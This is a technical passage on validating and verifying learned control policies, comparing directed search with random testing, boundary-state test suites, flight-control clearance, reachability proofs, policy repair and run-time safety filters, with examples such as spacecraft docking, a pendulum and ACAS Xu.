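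The search can also use a trained adversary, a second policy that chooses the disturbance at each step. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei tested a learned system that keeps aircraft apart by advising them on speed. They let adversaries control some of the 30 simulated aircraft and rewarded them for getting close to others. With one adversary, an average of 2.02 aircraft per episode lost safe separation, compared with 1.20 when that aircraft changed speed at random. With five adversaries, the averages were 5.30 and 5.20, so training them gave almost no advantage over random speed changes.

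These averages come from 200 episodes after training and exclude the episodes the adversaries needed to learn. They also don't show how many of the conflicts a better system could have avoided. An aircraft that is trying to get close to the others may leave them with no safe speed, which is the same problem as an unrecoverable start.

### Directed search against random sampling

A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of runs. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed each method 50 simulator runs to find failures in three trained agents. One parks a car, one keeps a simulated humanoid upright, and one (DonkeyCar) steers a car round a track using camera images.

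Their method trains a model on step-by-step records of the agent's training. Given a new starting configuration, the model predicts how the episode would unfold and scores the chance of failure. The simplest search with the model scores 3,000 candidates and runs the 50 with the highest scores. The other searches start from failures in the training records and alter them. A failure counted only if its configuration didn't match a recorded failure to four decimal places.

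| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New failures in 50 random runs | 0.5 | at most 4 | fewer than 1 |
| New failures in 50 runs, best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Failure rate on recorded configurations, rerun with the final agent | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |

Search clearly finds more failures than random testing, but the DonkeyCar comparison is suspicious. An agent that fails on 12.8 percent of roads should fail about six times in 50 random runs, yet random testing found fewer than one failure on average. Perhaps the recorded roads were harder than those in the random test. If the 12.8 percent figure is right, search found about twice as many failures as random sampling would have, rather than over twelve times as many.

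The budgets are also equal only if we count just the simulator runs made after training. The search had already used between 5,099 and 12,000 recorded episodes per agent. An evaluator who has the training records needs no extra runs to get these episodes, but somebody testing a policy supplied by another company might not have the records. The table also shows only the search that did best on each task, and an evaluator wouldn't know beforehand which one that would be. On DonkeyCar, the other two searches found only 3.8 and 4.7 new failures.

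Lin and colleagues found that directed search often did no better than random testing. They chose agents that failed in fewer than 0.5 percent of random tests and measured how many tests each method needed to find the first failure, averaged over 20 repeats.

| Task | Random | Four earlier directed methods | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 658 to 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 567 to 836 | 70 |
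| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 to over 96,000 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,117 to 4,008 | 525 |

On the first two tasks, all four earlier methods needed more tests than random sampling did. The Lunar Lander differences are mostly small enough to be luck. That agent failed in 164 of 100,000 random tests, so random sampling should need about 610 tests on average, and three of the four methods were at or close to that figure. The Cart Pole differences are too large to be luck.

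The totals for two of the earlier methods, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, leave out the 2,000 passing random tests that each began with. Collecting these tests on Cart Pole would have produced four or five failures. Counting the initial tests would raise MDPFuzz's total on Mountain Car from 96 to 2,096, about the same as random sampling.

Three of the four methods relied mainly on the agent's reward to guide the search. On Cart Pole, every passing run earns exactly 500 however close the pole comes to falling, so the reward could not direct the search toward runs that nearly failed. The safety margin would have been a better guide because it distinguishes a pole that stayed within 2 degrees of upright from one that reached 11 degrees, just inside the 12-degree limit.

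Lin and colleagues' own method uses no results from earlier runs. A person first predicts which starts are likely to be hardest, such as the extreme positions and speeds in Cart Pole. The method tests starts near those values and places the remaining tests in the least-sampled parts of the region. For Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the prediction was slightly wrong, but the method still needed only a fifth as many tests as random sampling. This is a good reason to run the edge set before buying or building a complicated search.

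### Building a test suite from boundary states

Testers can search for hard starting states without using the policy. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) did this for agents trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros.

Their search tries actions one after another from the start of a level. When the character loses a life, the search goes back to the last state with an untried action and continues from there. Because the game can respond to an action in more than one way, the search repeats each action. If the rarest response has a 10 percent chance, 22 repeats give about a 90 percent chance of seeing it.

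The search ends when the character completes the level. The successful path is the reference trace. Boundary states are the states on this path where a different action led to a dead end. The character can still survive from a boundary state, but one wrong action can make survival impossible.

Tappler and colleagues turned these states into three kinds of test suite:

- The simple suite replays the reference trace up to each boundary state, then lets the agent play for 40 steps.
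- The interval suite also hands over control a few steps before or after each boundary state.
- The action-coverage suite goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every combination of k actions before handing over.

Each test ran ten times, and a run counted as a failure if the character lost a life. In the simple suite, an agent with a large set of actions failed in about 38 percent of runs, and one that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10 percent. The interval suite found failures near the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite had missed, although it started the agent only a few steps away.

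The first two suites avoid unrecoverable starts because every start lies on a path that completed the level. The search used only the two actions available to all the agents, so every agent had the moves it needed to survive. The action-coverage suite doesn't have this guarantee, because its arbitrary actions can put the character in an unrecoverable position before the agent takes over.

The same idea works for the pendulum, except that a formula replaces the search. At 0.8 radians, a boundary suite could start the pendulum at outward speeds of 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 radians per second, just below the recoverable limit of 3.65, then do the same at other angles.

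### Flight-control clearance

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of gaps between test points long before learned policies. Before a new flight control program goes to flight tests, they have to show that it meets a list of criteria, a process called clearance. Joos (2009) explains in *Flight control law clearance using optimization-based worst-case search* that the criteria must hold for all admissible aircraft parameters, pilot inputs and flight conditions.

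Engineers traditionally choose a grid of points across the range of speeds and altitudes, and at each one they check combinations of the extreme values of the uncertain parameters. This finds the worst case if it occurs at one of the grid points and at one of those combinations, but it can miss a worst case that lies in between. In one analysis of an industry-scale aircraft model, a method that varied the parameters continuously found violations in three cases that the conventional check had cleared.

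Researchers began to add optimisation to the grid. In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén used both a grid and global optimisation to search for the worst parameter combination for a function that limits the load on a simulated aircraft during manoeuvres. In *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite searched for the worst pilot inputs and the worst aircraft parameters at the same time. Searching for both together matters because the most dangerous pilot input for one aircraft may be harmless for a slightly heavier one.

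The choice of function to minimise mattered as much here as it does for learned agents. Varga calls this choice a crucial step and requires the function to reach its minimum where the clearance criteria are potentially most violated.

The European project COFCLUO then tested optimisation on an industrial benchmark. It compared the results with a conventional solution that used a grid of parameters and a finite number of manoeuvres, according to TRIMIS's *clearance flight control laws using optimisation*. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of the project describes industrial practice as mainly grids and random sampling. Airbus wanted to detect bad behaviour earlier, while design changes were still cheap. It hoped either to find worst cases faster or to obtain a "continuously cleared region (rather than a finite set of points)".

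Optimisation can find a violation more easily than it can show that a region has none. To rule out violations by minimising the safety margin, the engineer has to know that the search found the lowest margin in the region, and most search methods can't guarantee that.

### What a search result means

One violation is enough to show that a policy isn't safe throughout the region, but the evaluator should first rerun the simulation from that start with a smaller time step, because a search can find simulator errors as easily as policy failures. The evaluator may also want to check that the start is recoverable.

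If a search finds no violation within its budget, another method, or the same one with different random choices, might still find one. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares tools that ran ten times on each of several benchmark problems. On one problem, CC4, one tool found a violation in all ten runs, while others succeeded in seven, four, two and one. An engineer who ran the weakest of these tools only once would probably have missed the violation.

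Violations can be harder to find in learned controllers than in conventional ones. Song and colleagues collected nine industrial systems, including a cruise control, a chemical reactor and a rocket lander, and trained neural network controllers for them. They concluded that existing falsification methods, mostly designed for conventional controllers, weren't effective enough on the learned ones.

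Evaluators can judge how much evidence a search provides when it finds no violations by running the same search on policies with known faults. For docking, they could alter the policy so that it stops braking when the deputy starts in a chosen patch of the region, then shrink the patch until the search no longer finds it. If the search finds patches covering 0.1 percent of the region in nearly every repeat but misses most of those covering 0.01 percent, then finding no violations in the real policy is reasonable evidence against faults of the larger size. This evidence is still weaker than it appears, because a real fault may not resemble the planted ones.

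Failures found by search can't be used to estimate a policy's failure rate. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the best search on the parking task found new failures in 29 percent of its runs, but the agent failed on only 1.4 percent of the recorded configurations. The search selected runs that were likely to fail, so a better search would have produced a higher percentage for the same agent.

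The number of failures also does not measure how many different faults a policy has. On DonkeyCar, one search produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures already in the training records. Nearly all of the other 3.8 showed the same kind of behaviour.

The upper bound on the violation rate requires random starts, so clean runs from a search don't count towards it. An evaluator who wants both a bound and a search has to split the budget, such as 500 of 1,000 runs for each. If all 500 random starts are clean, the bound is 0.6 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 clean random starts. The 500 search runs have a much better chance of finding a rare violation than random starts would, if the margin leads the search towards it.

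## Proving safety for every start in a region

When a search finds no violation, a better search might find one. To rule that out, an engineer needs an argument that covers every start in the region. For learned policies, this argument usually comes from reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of starts through time instead of each one separately.

### Following a box through time

The analysis begins with a box of starts, meaning a range for each state variable, and then repeats four steps:

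1. Calculate limits on the actions that the policy can choose anywhere in the box.
2. Use these limits and the equations of motion to calculate a new box that contains every state the system could reach by the next time step.
3. Check whether any state in the new box breaks the constraint.
4. Return to step 1 with the new box.

Each new box must contain every state the system can reach at that step from the first box, but it may also include states the system can't reach. Engineers call such a box an over-approximation. If no box contains a state that breaks the constraint, no start in the first box leads to a violation at any of the steps covered.

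The crude pendulum policy applies a torque of −10 times the angle. For a box of starts at rest with leans between 0.4 and 0.5 radians, the torque is between −5 and −4. The angular acceleration is 15 sin θ + 3u. The gravity term is between 5.84 and 7.19 and the motor term is between −15 and −12, so their sum is between −9.16 and −4.81 rad/s². After one step of 0.05 seconds, the velocity is between −0.458 and −0.240 radians per second, and the angle is between 0.377 and 0.488 radians. These angles are well within the limit of 1 radian, so the analysis continues with the new box.

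The proof normally covers a fixed number of steps. It can cover all future time if the set of states at one step lies inside the set at the step before, because every later set then lies inside that earlier set too. Kresse and colleagues obtained such proofs for five cruise-control policies.

### Why the boxes grow

Repeating the pendulum calculation for half a second gives a disappointing result:

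| Time (s) | Angles in the computed box (rad) | Angles the pendulum actually reaches (rad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.377 to 0.488 | 0.385 to 0.480 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.37 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| 0.50 | −1.01 to 0.58 | −0.24 to −0.19 |

From these starts, the pendulum never leans more than about 0.5 radians, so it stays at least about half a radian from the safety limit. But after ten steps the computed box extends past the limit at −1 radian, so the proof fails.

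One cause is that the calculation bounds the policy and the dynamics separately. It combines the weakest gravity, at 0.4 radians, with the strongest torque, at 0.5, although the pendulum can't be at both angles at once. In *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) explain that this approach in effect treats the network as adversarial, as if it could output any action in its range whatever the state. Substituting the policy into the equation first gives 15 sin θ − 30θ, which lies between −7.81 and −6.16 over the same box, a range less than half as wide. For a real network, programs do something similar by bounding each action between two linear functions of the state.

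Even then, the pendulum's box would grow by about 21 percent per step near upright, compared with 40 percent when the two are bounded separately. The remaining growth, known as wrapping error, comes from the shape of the box. Pendulums that start further out swing back faster, so the states they reach after one step form a thin slanted line in the plane of angle and velocity. The smallest box around that line also contains a state in which the pendulum leans the furthest and moves back the slowest. No run reaches that state, but the calculation for the next step has to allow for it.

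### How splitting helps

Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate this with a function that includes the term (x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. Bounding the sum first and then squaring it gives the correct range of 0 to 4. Expanding the square and bounding each term separately gives −2 to 4, because x₁ can then take a different value in each term. Dividing the input region into 1,024 equal boxes raises the expanded formula's lower limit from −2 to −0.24.

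Splitting only the starting box may not be enough for a long rollout. In the pendulum example, using ten boxes a tenth as wide postpones the failure by about seven steps. At that rate, a proof for the full ten seconds would need roughly 10²⁷ boxes, so the engineer has to reduce the growth as well. The number of boxes also rises quickly with the number of state variables. Halving every range once makes 16 boxes for two-dimensional docking, which has four state variables, and 64 for three-dimensional docking.

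Branch-and-bound first tries to prove the property for the whole box. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the box, tries each part, and keeps dividing only the parts it has not proved safe. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a version that can also divide the set of states reached after, say, 15 steps, or the range of inputs to a single neuron. In a comparison with 96 pieces on two problems, allowing splits at later steps made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starts, and took 15 to 25 percent more computing time.

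### Proved, refuted or undecided

The analysis can end in three ways. If every box satisfies the constraint, the analysis proves the policy safe for those starts. If someone finds a start whose rollout violates the constraint, that rollout proves the policy unsafe. Falsification is often the quickest way to find such a start. If a box overlaps the unsafe states but nobody has found a violating run, the result is undecided, because the overlap may contain real violations or only states that the over-approximation added.

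More computing time can settle some undecided cases but not all. Kresse and colleagues point out that no algorithm can calculate the exact reachable states for every member of a sufficiently general class of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification programs, has a category for systems with neural network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues tested their program and five others on its 2025 problems, which cover nine systems and twelve specifications. Four of the specifications do not hold. One requires a pendulum to stay between 0 and 1 radian from upright during the second half of a one-second run, and a single sampled run that left this range refuted it.

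Their program proved six of the other eight specifications. The table compares some of its running times on a desktop computer with those of CORA, the strongest of the other five programs.

| Problem | State variables | Branch-and-bound | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 s | undecided |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
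| Quadrotor | 12 | undecided | undecided |
| Docking in two dimensions | 4 | undecided | undecided |

CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because it uses shapes that can tilt. Akinwande and colleagues use boxes with sides parallel to the axes, which fit poorly when a turning vehicle rotates the set of reachable states.

One region can contain starts that are proved safe, starts that are found unsafe and starts that remain undecided. Akinwande and colleagues analysed an emergency braking system that uses camera images. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, ruled out the cells where any of 5,000 simulated runs failed, and tried to prove the others safe, which left 3,868 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, and their image-based experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics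 processor. The other 2,752 cells, more than a quarter of the region, are still undecided.

### Docking in the competition

The docking problem in ARCH-COMP uses the spacecraft and speed limit of the running example but leaves out motion perpendicular to the orbital plane. The deputy starts between 70 and 106 m from the chief along each of the two remaining axes, with each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. The controller is a network with two layers of 256 neurons. The specification requires the deputy to obey the speed limit for 40 one-second steps.

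According to Kresse and colleagues, none of the 2025 entries certified the full starting region. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, four of the six programs, including their own, could handle this network, but all four left the problem undecided. Akinwande and colleagues nevertheless count docking among the specifications that hold. This is premature, because the only evidence is that sampling found no violation.

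They don't explain why docking is so hard, but the starting region suggests a reason. In its nearest corner, the deputy is 99 m from the chief, where the speed limit is 0.403 m/s. The deputy can start there at 0.396 m/s, only 0.007 m/s below the limit. If it coasts towards the chief, it will break the limit after about eleven seconds. The proof therefore has to show that the policy brakes when the deputy starts fast. An analysis that used only the allowed range of thrust would have to add 0.083 m/s to each velocity component in the first second. The possible speed would then be 0.51 m/s, so the proof would fail at once.

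A proof for 40 steps would also cover only the beginning of the approach. A deputy that starts in the nearest corner can travel at most about 16 m in 40 seconds without breaking the speed limit. Even if it flew at the limit all the way, it would need more than five and a half minutes to reach the chief.

### Repairing a policy until the proof succeeds

Kresse and colleagues proved a much stronger property for their own docking policies. Their starting region reaches 120 m along each axis instead of 106 m, with the same velocities. The deputy must obey the speed limit until it is within 0.35 m of the docking point along each axis. The last of the computed sets took more than 850 steps to get there. They also checked the speed limit between steps.

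Choosing a different kind of policy made the analysis easier. This policy divides the range of each state variable into 162 intervals, giving nearly 700 million cells, and applies the same thrust everywhere in a cell. The program can therefore look up the action for each cell instead of bounding a network's output. It still has to follow the boxes through the dynamics and split them wherever they cross cell boundaries.

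If a box might reach an unsafe state, the program repairs the policy:

1. It searches for a different action that would keep every state in the box safe for the next step.
2. If it finds none, it goes back one step, to the box from which the unsafe one came, and searches for actions that would keep the system safe for two steps. It goes further back if necessary.
3. It combines the required changes, since a cell can have only one action even if several boxes pass through it.
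4. It repeats the reachability analysis with the changed policy, because a new action can send the deputy somewhere it didn't go before.

Going back is necessary because the mistake may come well before the violation, as when a car brakes too late to avoid a wall. In the docking experiments, the program had to look two steps ahead 21 times.

Kresse and colleagues trained three policies from different seeds and certified all of them. The table also includes the competition's network, which they tested but did not certify. The two middle columns give the share of safe runs from the starting region before any repair, and from a circle of radius 130 m around the chief.

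| Policy | Safe runs, region | Safe runs, circle | Cells changed | Hours for proof and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition network | 100% | 95.2% | none | not certified |
| Seed 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Seed 2 | 100% | 95.6% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Seed 3 | 75.9% | 96.0% | 3,309 | 1.09 |

The second seed's policy needed no repair. It failed in 4.4 percent of the runs from the circle, but in none that began in the starting region. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only the starting region and therefore only about 7 percent of the circle. Someone who read only that the policy was "certified safe" might not expect these failures.

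The third seed's policy looked about as safe as the second's on the circle, but it failed in nearly a quarter of the runs from the region. After the repair, every start in the region was safe. The repair changed less than 0.001% of the cells, and the average reward rose from 3.00 to 3.06. Like the controller for the simulated car, the first seed's policy had no failures in any sampled run but still needed changes, in five cells.

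These results show that an engineer who is free to choose the policy can choose one that is easier to verify. In this case, that policy earned about the same reward as the competition's network. The results don't settle the competition's docking problem, because they concern different policies.

Repair is much faster when the unrecoverable states are known. In the cruise-control experiments, verification and repair for a region up to 30 m behind the car in front took an average of 163 seconds when only collisions were marked as unsafe. The average fell to 29 seconds when the program could record the unrecoverable states it found. It fell to 3 seconds when the program had the exact set of unrecoverable states from the start, because it then had to check only one step ahead.

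Ordinary retraining was less successful. Kresse and colleagues took one trained cruise-control network and trained it further five separate times, with a reward for keeping a larger distance. They tested each version at ten stages of training. At every stage, some rollouts from starts near the edge of the recoverable set ended in a collision.

### Working backwards from a collision

An analysis can also work backward from the unsafe states to find which earlier states could have led to them. If a collision can be traced back to an allowed start, that start is a possible counterexample.

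Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Researchers had proposed replacing the original design's very large table of advice with compact neural networks. Many verification studies had used these networks as test cases, but most had checked only their outputs, not whether the aircraft would collide.

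Bak and Tran divided the states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions. Each time this failed to prove the system safe, they made the cells smaller, and they eventually found starts from which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. The result applies to an early prototype, not to the collision-avoidance system that aircraft use.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. Real flights are less orderly, so these assumptions would have weakened a proof of safety. The collisions are more worrying because the networks failed even under these easy conditions.

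### Checking the network without the system

Many verification studies check only which actions a network can choose for a given range of inputs. This is much easier than following a rollout because it doesn't involve the dynamics, but it also proves less.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023), Corsi, Marzari and colleagues trained policies to steer a simulated endoscope through a colon. The policy receives the average brightness of each square in a four-by-four grid in the camera image. It can turn the endoscope up, down, left or right, or keep its direction, while the endoscope moves forward at a constant 3 mm/s.

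A bright area usually means the wall is close. The four properties therefore forbid the policy from turning towards an edge of the image when the squares along that edge are bright and the others are not. For each property, a verification program either finds 16 brightness values for which the policy makes the forbidden turn or proves that none exist.

They checked 300 policies from PPO, a standard training algorithm, and 300 from a version that also tries to limit contact with the wall.

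| Forbidden turn | Standard PPO, policies that can make it | Constrained PPO, policies that can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 | 221 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that satisfy all four properties | 0 | 3 |

The 300 violations in the first row mean that for each of 300 policies, there is at least one set of 16 numbers that makes it turn up when it shouldn't. The verification program can choose any numbers in the permitted ranges, including ones that correspond to images no colon would produce, so a violation doesn't mean that the policy drove the endoscope into the wall. Corsi and colleagues report that both algorithms reached the end of every simulated colon. For one standard policy, however, they marked places in a colon model where it broke the properties, mostly at sharp bends, so some violations matter in practice.

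Satisfying all four properties doesn't prove that a rollout is safe either. A policy that never turned would satisfy them all and still crash at the first bend. The proof shows only that the three successful policies never make the four forbidden turns, although Corsi and colleagues call them "completely safe".

Even so, proving safety is a good way to choose among policies. A proof covers every input in the stated range, unlike passing a set of test points, so it stays valid no matter how many policies were tried before.

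### What a proof depends on

A proof of safety applies to a mathematical model, and its conclusion can be wrong for the real system if the model leaves out something important. For example, a proof about the pendulum's step-by-step simulator could correctly certify the start at 0.8 radians and 4 radians per second, although a real pendulum starting there would swing past 1 radian.

Akinwande and colleagues convert all the competition problems into step-by-step models of this kind, so their proofs don't cover what happens between steps. Kresse and colleagues use the exact solution of the linear docking equations and bound the motion during each second. But those equations only approximate orbital motion, and the proof doesn't account for the approximation error.

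Sensing raises a similar problem. The docking proofs assume that the policy knows its exact position and velocity. In the emergency braking study, a second neural network replaces the camera, generating images from the distance and four small random inputs that vary the image. The proof covers every image this network can generate within the limits set for its inputs, but not a dirty lens or a kind of obstacle that the network never learned to generate.

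The proof also needs limits on disturbances. The competition's docking problem has no disturbances, so its thrusters always produce exactly the force requested. At the fastest start in the nearest corner, an extra push of 0.09 newtons in the direction of travel for one second would use up the margin unless the policy was already braking. An engineer can account for disturbances by adding a range of forces at each step, but the boxes then grow faster and the proof is more likely to fail.

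Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, represent actuator limits, time delays and unmodelled dynamics as an unknown component whose behaviour has a known bound. Their method proves a different property, that the paths from different starts converge, but this proof also no longer holds if the real error is larger than the bound.

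A proof also applies only to the horizon and starting region it was computed for, so a 40-step proof doesn't rule out a violation at step 41. The competition's docking region covers only about 3 percent of the ring of possible starting positions, which lies in the orbital plane between 100 and 150 m from the chief. The policy may behave differently elsewhere in the ring, so the other parts need their own proofs.

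Moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional docking adds two state variables. With 162 intervals per variable, a policy like those of Kresse and colleagues would have about 18 trillion cells instead of 700 million. The analysis examines only the cells that the deputy might enter, but there would be many more of those too. The number of variables doesn't by itself determine whether an analysis succeeds. Jafarpour and colleagues analysed a line of vehicles with up to 200 state variables, using fast but fairly simple bounds. The quadrotor in the competition has only 12, and all the programs that Akinwande and colleagues tried on it left it undecided.

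Finally, the program that calculates the boxes has to be correct. Computers round numbers, and rounding in the wrong direction can make a box slightly too small. Kresse and colleagues allow for rounding errors in their bounds or check that a calculation is exact.

### Protecting the system without proving the policy safe

Run time assurance can also guarantee safety, by filtering the policy's actions before they reach the system. If the filter allows only actions that keep the system in a control invariant set where the constraint holds, a system that starts in that set stays there whatever actions the policy outputs. The engineer has to prove that the filter works but doesn't need to analyse the network.

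Proving that a safety filter works is often much easier than proving that the policy itself is safe. For docking, the proof only has to show that the thrusters can slow the deputy quickly enough, which takes a few lines of arithmetic. For a policy with millions of weights, a filter may be the only practical way to guarantee safety.

But the guarantee applies to the policy and filter together. As the ablation study showed, policies that work well with a filter can fail badly without it. The guarantee also depends on the filter's model and sensors, as a reachability proof does. The filter must also finish its calculation before the next action is due. Even then, the guarantee may not ensure that the deputy ever docks, since a filter can keep it safe by stopping it repeatedly.

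Repaired policies like those Kresse and colleagues produce are a compromise between the two. The corrections work like a filter that acts only in certain cells, but the program calculates them in advance and then verifies the corrected policy, so no separate controller has to step in during flight.

Engineers can also combine a proof with a filter. Kresse and colleagues describe a 2024 method that uses verification to find the parts of the state space where the policy might be unsafe, then runs the filter only there. An undecided result is still useful because engineers can leave the filter on in that part of the state space.
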